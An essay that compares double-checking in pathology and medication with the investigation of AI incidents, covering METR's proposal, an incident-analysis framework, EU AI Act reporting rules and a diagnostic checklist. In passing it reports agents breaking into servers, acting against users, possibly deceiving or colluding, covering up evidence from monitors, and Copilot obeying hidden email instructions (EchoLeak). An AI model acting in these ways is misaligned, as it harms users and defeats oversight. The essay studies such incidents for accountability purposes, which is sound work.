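Varma, McCluggage and colleagues, four pathologists working in Britain, accept second opinions for difficult cases but argue that routine review is poor value and could increase the risk of error. For example, suppose the first pathologist is wrong about 20 of 1,000 slides. A second pathologist catches 14 of those errors but also wrongly disputes 2% of the 980 correct diagnoses, which is about 20. If the hospital always accepts the second opinion, it ends up with about 26 errors instead of 20, made up of the 6 that the second pathologist missed and the 20 or so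 new ones.

Now suppose the hospital reviews 1,000 difficult slides, of which the first pathologist got 100 wrong. With the same second pathologist, errors fall to about 48. (All of these numbers are invented.) So it makes sense to choose which cases to review, and to treat a disagreement as a reason to look again. The College says that reviewing selected types of case finds important errors more efficiently than reviewing random ones, and suggests a third opinion for some disagreements.

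Dintzis and colleagues also mention that review adds work, slows reports and can cause tension between coworkers, and they warn that time pressure can make a review superficial. They did not calculate whether the benefits justify the expense.

### Double-checking medicines

Two nurses who check a dose are checking an action, like the workers who verify a valve in a nuclear plant. Even if they check it perfectly, the patient will still get the wrong drug when the doctor has misdiagnosed the disease. Research on double checks is useful here mainly for showing how people behave when their job is to check a colleague.

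Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that two nurses make fewer errors than one. They rated only three studies as good. One of those found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rules. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

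The largest trial took place in a geriatric unit in Australia and covered 129,234 doses over 46 weeks. Two wards switched between single and double checks, in opposite orders, while a third always double-checked. The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks, a difference of about one error in every 1,160 doses. Errors also fell in all three wards as the trial went on, possibly because staff knew that researchers were counting errors. According to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

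Another trial found a bigger effect when researchers gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted two mistakes. Nurses caught the wrong drug in 100% of double-check scenarios and 54% of single-check ones. They caught the wrong dose in 33% and 9% respectively, but that difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is also flawed because the double-check group handled insulin and the single-check group handled a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin.

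In the good-quality study that favoured double-checking, observers watched nurses in a Finnish hospital give 1,058 doses. The odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so the nurses may have skipped them when they were rushed and more likely to make mistakes anyway.

### Telling the checker the answer

Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and needs 10 mg of a drug per kilogram, for a total dose of 120 mg. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg and draws up 210 mg.

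In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect. She holds up the syringe and asks, "That's 210 mg, isn't it?" The second nurse looks at the syringe, sees 210 and agrees. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the patient's weight in the chart, calculates a dose of 120 mg and only then looks at the syringe. If the weight in the chart is wrong, both kinds of check will fail.

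Hospitals often mistake primed checks, in which the first person tells the second what to expect, for independent ones. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in one hospital, which required a double check for 3,563 of the doses.

| Kind of check where the hospital required one | Doses | Share |
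|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses therefore followed the rule more than 93% of the time, if any completed check counts. Yet the researchers found no significant link between the required checks and errors. Their best estimate was 11% lower odds of an error, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 21% higher. A modest benefit is still possible, but the checks took a lot of time, averaging 6.4 minutes each.

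This study is good evidence that primed checks do little, but it included only 36 independent checks, too few to show that those fail. In the simulated trial, nurses caught both planted mistakes more often when the check was independent. That supports the usual advice to withhold the answer, though the trial was small and did not randomly assign nurses to primed or independent checks. None of the studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed compared error rates between the two kinds of check in the care of real patients.

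Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses for which the hospital did not require it, and the odds of an error in those doses were 29% lower. Nurses who ask for help may pay more attention to the answer, or more careful nurses may be the ones who ask. The study can't separate these explanations, but either way the result is a poor argument for making the check compulsory everywhere.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied to Koyama and colleagues that hospitals should keep using independent double checks, but judiciously. This seems right for rare, dangerous errors, because a mistake that kills one patient in a hundred thousand would hardly show up in most of these studies.

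### Why the second check becomes a formality

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip or weaken checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms or the lack of a second nurse. Some deliberately skip a check when the drug seems low-risk or they trust their colleague. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, described the second checks there as "largely performative", with the first nurse talking the second through each item.

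People can easily skip the hardest part of a double check. In one study that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses at a children's hospital followed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time, but double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, the median participant completed one of the seven double-check items.

Double checking can also diffuse responsibility, with each person relying on the other. The first nurse takes slightly less care because someone will check the dose, and the second because a competent colleague prepared it. A junior nurse may also notice a mistake and say nothing because the colleague is senior. Koyama and colleagues' evidence on diffusion comes mostly from qualitative studies, so it is reasonable to believe that it happens but hard to say how many errors it causes. The simulated trial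 did record nurses deferring to seniority.

Hospitals have tried reminders, training and barcode systems to make nurses check more consistently. Zhao and colleagues report that several of these efforts improved compliance, although the evaluations were limited. But the children's hospital in the 2020 study already had very high compliance. A second nurse's signature shows that she was there, but usually not how she reached her answer.

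### Do checklists and pauses help?

A doctor can also check a diagnosis alone, by working through a checklist of possible diseases or taking a diagnostic time-out, a pause to ask "What else could this be?" Both methods take little effort and are meant to prevent premature closure, which is settling on a diagnosis too early.

The evidence for checklists is much thinner than for second readings. Graber and colleagues recommend checklists to remind doctors of diseases and organ systems they haven't considered, and say there is "early evidence" that such mental techniques may reduce errors. They concede that nobody has evaluated the relative impact of the measures they suggest. They give no figures on how much checklists reduce diagnostic errors or whether novices benefit more than experienced doctors.

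They do expect specific prompts to work better than a general instruction to stop and think. Koyama and colleagues cite a study of chemotherapy checklists in which step-by-step instructions helped people detect more errors than abstract reminders did. That study concerned medicines rather than diagnoses, but it fits the view of Al Essa and colleagues that missing knowledge leaves people open to bias, because a reminder to consider alternatives is of little use to someone who can't think of any.

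Another weakness of a time-out is that the same person does the thinking twice. Graber and colleagues suggest that combining several doctors' opinions may be much more accurate than having one doctor reconsider.

### Investigating a wrong diagnosis

Hospitals usually investigate accidents with a root cause analysis, in which a small team works out what happened and why, then recommends changes. Traditionally these teams looked for faults in the system, such as a lost test result, and sent questions about a doctor's judgement to a separate peer review. Graber and colleagues argue that this division doesn't suit diagnostic errors, because most involve both kinds of problem. In one series of 209 emergency department cases, 92% involved a problem with reasoning.

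They change the usual method in several ways.

| | Usual root cause analysis | Adapted for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Within about 72 hours | Immediately, if possible |
| The clinicians involved | Seldom on the team | On the team |
| Patients and families | Sometimes interviewed | Always involved in some way |
| Main questions | What failed in the system? | The same, plus how did the reasoning go wrong? |

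The investigation starts at once because memories of what people were thinking fade within days. A medical record may show that a doctor ordered a scan at noon, but it probably won't show that she was covering for a sick colleague or had thought of another disease. A neutral interviewer, ideally a peer, first asks open questions about what she was considering and why, whether anything else came to mind, how certain she was, and what she didn't know at the time.

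The team then finds the step at which the diagnosis went wrong. The doctor may have lacked knowledge of the disease, lacked or misread information about the patient, or had everything she needed but put it together badly. Graber and colleagues report that this last error, faulty synthesis, occurred in 83% of cases in one study, while faulty knowledge accounted for only 3% of wrong diagnoses. The team sorts its findings under the case, the patient, the conditions of care and the clinician's reasoning, so that it doesn't stop at blaming a careless doctor. Graber and colleagues also suggest comparing the failure with a similar case that doctors diagnosed quickly and correctly.

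Putting the clinicians on the team is the most debatable part. They know things nobody else does, and they are more likely to talk openly if the investigation isn't meant to find someone to punish. But they have a reason to remember their decisions as sensible, and their account may prime the rest of the team just as the first nurse primes the second. One compromise, which Graber and colleagues do not propose, would be to interview the clinicians on the first day, then have the other members form a view from the records before everyone meets.

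Root cause analysis also comes too late to protect the patient whose case prompted it. It checks how people diagnose, which might help with the next case, whereas a second reading can stop the wrong treatment.

### Which lessons apply to AI failures?

A second pathologist can examine the same slide days later, but an AI service changes constantly, and a failure may come and go, as Anthropic's dropped-token bug did. A developer who wants a useful second reading therefore has to save the model version, settings, inputs and logs before changing anything. Containment can destroy this evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt its compromised package store in July 2026, it also erased the agents' message board.

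When two pathologists disagree, the hospital may have to ask a third. A doctor can't give a patient the disease again to check the diagnosis, but two engineers can often settle a disagreement by switching the suspected cause back on and seeing whether the failure returns. Developers therefore have less reason than doctors to settle disputes by seniority or vote, provided they can reproduce the failure.

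The figures from pathology don't carry over to AI incidents. Pathologists classify slides using established categories, and many slides are routine. A serious AI incident may be unlike anything the investigators have seen, and it may have three causes, as both of Claude's declines did. The first diagnosis of an AI incident is probably wrong or incomplete more often than 2% to 5% of the time. That would make a second check more valuable, but the checker is also more likely to be wrong.

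The difference between primed and independent checks probably carries over from medicine, because it depends on how people treat an answer they have already heard. Anthropic saw a similar effect in software when its monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions after the company removed the model's excuses. An engineer checking a diagnosis could receive the symptoms and raw evidence, write down a likely cause and a test that would rule it out, and only then read the first engineer's explanation. This takes longer than approving a write-up, so it makes most sense for fixes that are hard to reverse.

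People checking a diagnosis may stay more attentive in AI investigations than on a hospital ward. Nurses check doses all day, and most of the doses are right. At a company with a few serious incidents a year, the checks are rarer and more interesting. Routine code review is much more like the nurses' work, so requiring a second engineer to sign every diagnosis, however small, could easily produce the same quick agreement.

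The College advises pathology laboratories to record the results of case reviews and watch for areas of poor agreement. AI developers could also keep such records, noting each first diagnosis, what the second person concluded without seeing it, and which of the two conclusions later evidence supported. After a few dozen incidents, including minor ones, a developer would have a rough idea of how often its checkers catch wrong diagnoses and reject correct ones.

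## Checklists and legal rules for investigating AI incidents

Pathologists have a formal recommendation that an independent colleague review selected diagnoses before treatment begins. There seems to be no equally direct recommendation for AI incidents. The nearest equivalents are a proposal from METR, an academic framework for failures of AI agents, and two sets of European Union rules. All four direct investigators to look for causes, but only METR's proposal clearly calls for a second investigator, and no company has to follow it.

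### What METR wants investigators to ask

METR published its proposal on 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI had linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. According to METR's *Updates*, it covers the questions that an outside investigation should answer, the access this might take, and how investigators should share their findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions. Some concern the scope of the misbehaviour and the motives behind it:

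- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards switched on?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did the agent actively deceive people, or collude with other copies of the model?
- Would it have done something worse in different circumstances?

The rest concern the cause:

- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour?
- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
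- Would the developer's planned countermeasures reliably address the root causes?

The question about countermeasures is similar to second-person verification as pathologists practise it, because it covers repairs that the developer has planned but may not have made yet.

METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wants them to have complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident, and to be able to interview staff. With access to the training data, investigators could use AI classifiers to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablating parts of the training data.

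A transcript can show that an agent broke into a server, but not whether the agent would have stopped if it had known the server was real. Anthropic had to rerun Mythos 5 to find that out. Similarly, a search of the training data might show that training rewarded such behaviour, but only the staff could explain why they chose those training tasks.

METR and Redwood got only part of this access at OpenAI, on terms agreed the day after METR published its proposal. They could answer many of the questions about scope and motive, but few about cause, because they could not run the research model or study its training.

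METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so fully investigating every case would be unrealistic. METR asks companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious. But deciding which ones are serious depends on an early diagnosis. The OpenAI staff who let ExploitGym continue in June 2026, for example, would probably not have asked for an outside investigation.

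### A framework for agent failures

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to come up with possible explanations and decide which records would test them. It borrows from aviation accident investigation, which traces a crash from the crew's last mistake back to the organisation behind it.

| Type of factor | Where to look | Example | Most useful records |
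|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and methods, system prompt, scaffolding | After a change to its system prompt, xAI's Grok brought up South African politics in unrelated conversations | Change logs, system documentation, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, the available information | A support agent gives generic advice because a usage limit blocks its access to a customer's orders | User prompts, material the agent read, tool errors and settings |
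| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decisions, actions | A coding agent overlooks existing code and plans to write it again | The agent's reasoning and actions |

Scaffolding is the code around a model that structures its inputs and connects it to tools. The agent's reasoning and actions can also help investigators find system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to describe observable flaws in what an agent does, and they do not assume that it thinks like a person.

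System and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which leads to the harm. So "the agent misunderstood the request" is an incomplete diagnosis even when true, because something about the system or the situation made the misunderstanding likely.

An outsider can use this framework to explain only part of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak confidential information. The scaffolding did not filter out the instructions, and Copilot had access to an inbox that anyone could write to. But the public record does not show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, and to judge whether Microsoft's patch was adequate, Ezell and colleagues would need the agent's logs and reasoning, documentation of its defences, and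 a record of what the patch changed.

### An agent that paid twice

Suppose a company's AI accounts agent pays a supplier's €4,800 invoice twice. The transcript shows that it sent the payment, received the message "Request timed out", wrote that the payment had failed, and tried again. An engineer decides that the model jumps to conclusions and plans to add an instruction never to pay the same invoice twice.

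| Type of factor | Possible cause | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| System | An update last week shortened error messages, cutting the bank's warning that the payment might have gone through | Change log; scaffolding log with the message before and after shortening |
| Contextual | The bank's service was slow, and the invoice was due that day | The bank tool's error record; the agent's instructions |
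| Cognitive | The agent treated a timeout as a refusal | The agent's reasoning and its two payment requests |

All three could be true, and the engineer has found only the last. A colleague could replay the incident many times, with the bank's full message in half of the runs. If the agent usually checks the payment's status when it sees the full message, the shortening matters. If it pays again just as often with the full message as without it, the engineer's diagnosis looks more plausible.

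The new instruction would probably stop double payments in either case, which would make the diagnosis look right. But the scaffolding would still cut warnings from other tools, such as the one that files the company's taxes. The instruction could also stop the agent from retrying a payment that really had failed.

The framework helps people think of causes they might have missed. It has no rule for which explanation to test first, and it does not require someone other than the engineer to run the test. Ezell and colleagues want developers to give incident investigators extra records on request, and note that nobody outside the developers currently validates or oversees the developers' own analyses.

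### The EU's rule on altering a system

The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by limiting what a company may do to a system before the authorities know about an incident. Article 73 covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

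The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report the incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, also forbids any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes" until the provider has informed the authorities. The article does not require their approval or set a waiting period, so a provider could change the system five minutes after informing them. Read literally, the rule covers only investigations, so it may not apply to a rollback or a repair.

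The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the rule more broadly, covering any change that could hamper the assessment. This includes software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying logs. Under the draft, a company would probably have to notify the authorities before a rollback. It could save a copy of the system and its logs, notify them, and still restore the earlier version within the hour.

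The legal test for cause also differs from what an engineer looks for. Under the draft, a malfunction causes harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. For example, a provider might establish that a bank refused someone a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly marked the person as unreliable. That would be enough to require a report, but the provider might still not know why the system made the mistake.

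### Which systems, and from when?

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised the AI Act, partly because technical standards were late. The revised timetable does not postpone Article 73, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But according to *Article 113*, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Article 73 presumably has little practical effect until those dates.

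Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. *Article 111*, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applies the rules to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, although providers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Machinery has moved to its own regulation, which is supposed to take over the requirements of Article 73, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

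Few of the failures at Anthropic and OpenAI would clearly have fallen under this rule. The draft guidance lists "significant drops in accuracy" as a possible malfunction, but the drop must also occur in a high-risk system and lead to one of the serious harms. A coding assistant that gets worse for six weeks would probably not qualify.

### Reports under the code of practice

A separate duty in the AI Act is more relevant to those two companies. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a legal category aimed at the most capable models, must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They can show they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

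Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises Commitment 9 of the code, on incidents. Companies that sign the code must report the chain of events, the model's involvement, a root cause analysis and any corrective action. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The company must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

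This timetable lets a company revise its diagnosis. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 explanation of Claude's break-ins could have gone into a first report, and the September correction into an update. But if the company itself decides when an incident is resolved, it may stop too soon, as Anthropic did when it first announced that it had resolved the dropped-token bug.

The code is less specific about how to find a root cause. Commenting on an earlier draft, Ezell and colleagues complained that the EU had not explained how companies should conduct the analysis or what information they should use. The Commission has since published a reporting template whose fields, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general purpose AI*, match the information in Commitment 9. Such a template can standardise what companies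 report, but a company can still enter a wrong diagnosis in a "root cause" field.

Article 73 does not require a second person to check the diagnosis, and the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code doesn't mention one. A regulator who reads a report could do this check, but would need technical expertise, which Ezell and colleagues warn may be lacking, and would usually have only the company's account at first. The rule against altering the system still helps preserve evidence that would let the regulator reach an independent conclusion.

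### Keeping the evidence

Notifying a regulator before a change helps only if the evidence still exists. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, explains that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily lost or overwritten by the time a provider learns of it. The Commission therefore considers it essential for providers to keep track of this information before an incident occurs.

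Much of the loss is automatic. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. These limits protect users' privacy, but a slow investigation can take longer than the storage period. Anthropic found the first sign of the dropped-token bug about eight months before it had an explanation, so any user requests stored under the 30-day default would have been deleted long before then.

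Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a short default period and extending it when an investigation begins. They also suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases or financial decisions. A developer could add a rule that nobody ships a fix until someone has stopped the automatic deletion of the relevant records.

Logs also need protection from the agents they record. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat tools for observing AI systems as security-critical, because those systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Later that month, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities.

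### Five questions before a fix

The following checklist combines these proposals and rules with practices from medicine and software engineering, and nobody has tested the combination.

| Question | Basis |
|---|---|
| What else changed? | Ezell and colleagues on change logs for the model and its scaffolding |
| What does the diagnosis fail to explain? | *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* on the danger of stopping at the first diagnosis |
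| What result would disprove it? | Google's advice to choose tests that separate rival explanations |
| Who, other than its author, has tried to disprove it? | METR's proposal, as The Decoder reports it; the College of American Pathologists on independent review before treatment |
| Has someone preserved the evidence? | The limit on altering systems in the European Commission's text of Article 73 |

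Each answer should name something that another person can look up, such as a test result or the location of the saved logs. "Yes" is not enough for the last two questions, and "nothing" should be a rare answer to the first two.

The checklist would have applied in August 2025, when Anthropic was about to remove the workaround for its dropped-token bug because it believed mismatched arithmetic precision was the root cause.

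Asking what else had changed would have helped a little. The August rewrite made three changes at once. Releasing them separately would have made the later failure easier to trace, but it wouldn't have revealed the second fault in advance.

Asking what the diagnosis failed to explain might have revealed nothing, because it accounted for the occasional missing tokens and the workaround was hiding further symptoms. Someone could have checked whether precision explained every case from December 2024 only if those cases were still on record.

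The third question would have helped most. If mismatched precision was the whole cause, repairing it should have stopped the most probable token from ever going missing, even with the workaround switched off. The engineers could have tested this by comparing an offline copy's choices at temperature zero with those of an exact calculation. A single missing token would have disproved the diagnosis before any user saw a bad answer. Their reproducer showed that the precision mismatch could remove a token, but it did not rule out other causes. Anthropic does not say whether it tried the broader test.

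The test could still have missed the second fault, which appeared only with certain combinations of model configuration and batch size. If one of ten combinations triggered it, an engineer who tested five at random would miss it half the time. A second person, ideally one of the compiler's engineers, might have improved the odds of finding it by choosing different combinations.

An easier option would have been to leave the workaround running for a few weeks and count how often it changed the result, if its design allowed that. After a complete repair, the count should have fallen to zero.

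### Would people just tick the boxes?

One objection is that a checklist can become a formality, as many of the nurses' double checks did. An engineer with an outage to fix could easily write "reviewed by a colleague" without having anyone check the diagnosis.

Legal reporting may make this worse. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents. A company's lawyers might not want an honest answer to "What does the diagnosis fail to explain?" on file. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

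Some checklist questions are harder to answer without doing the work. An engineer can answer "Have you considered alternatives?" with a simple yes, but "What result would disprove this, and what happened when someone looked for it?" requires a test and an outcome, which a colleague can check against the logs. The engineer can still choose a test that the diagnosis will easily pass, so it would be better for the colleague to propose one before reading the engineer's answer.

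A company can also skip the checklist for changes that it can reverse in minutes and whose failure would be obvious, but require it before retraining a model, removing a safeguard or deleting records. Someone could occasionally repeat the test described on an old incident's form. If the test doesn't exist or gives a different result, the checklist has become a formality.
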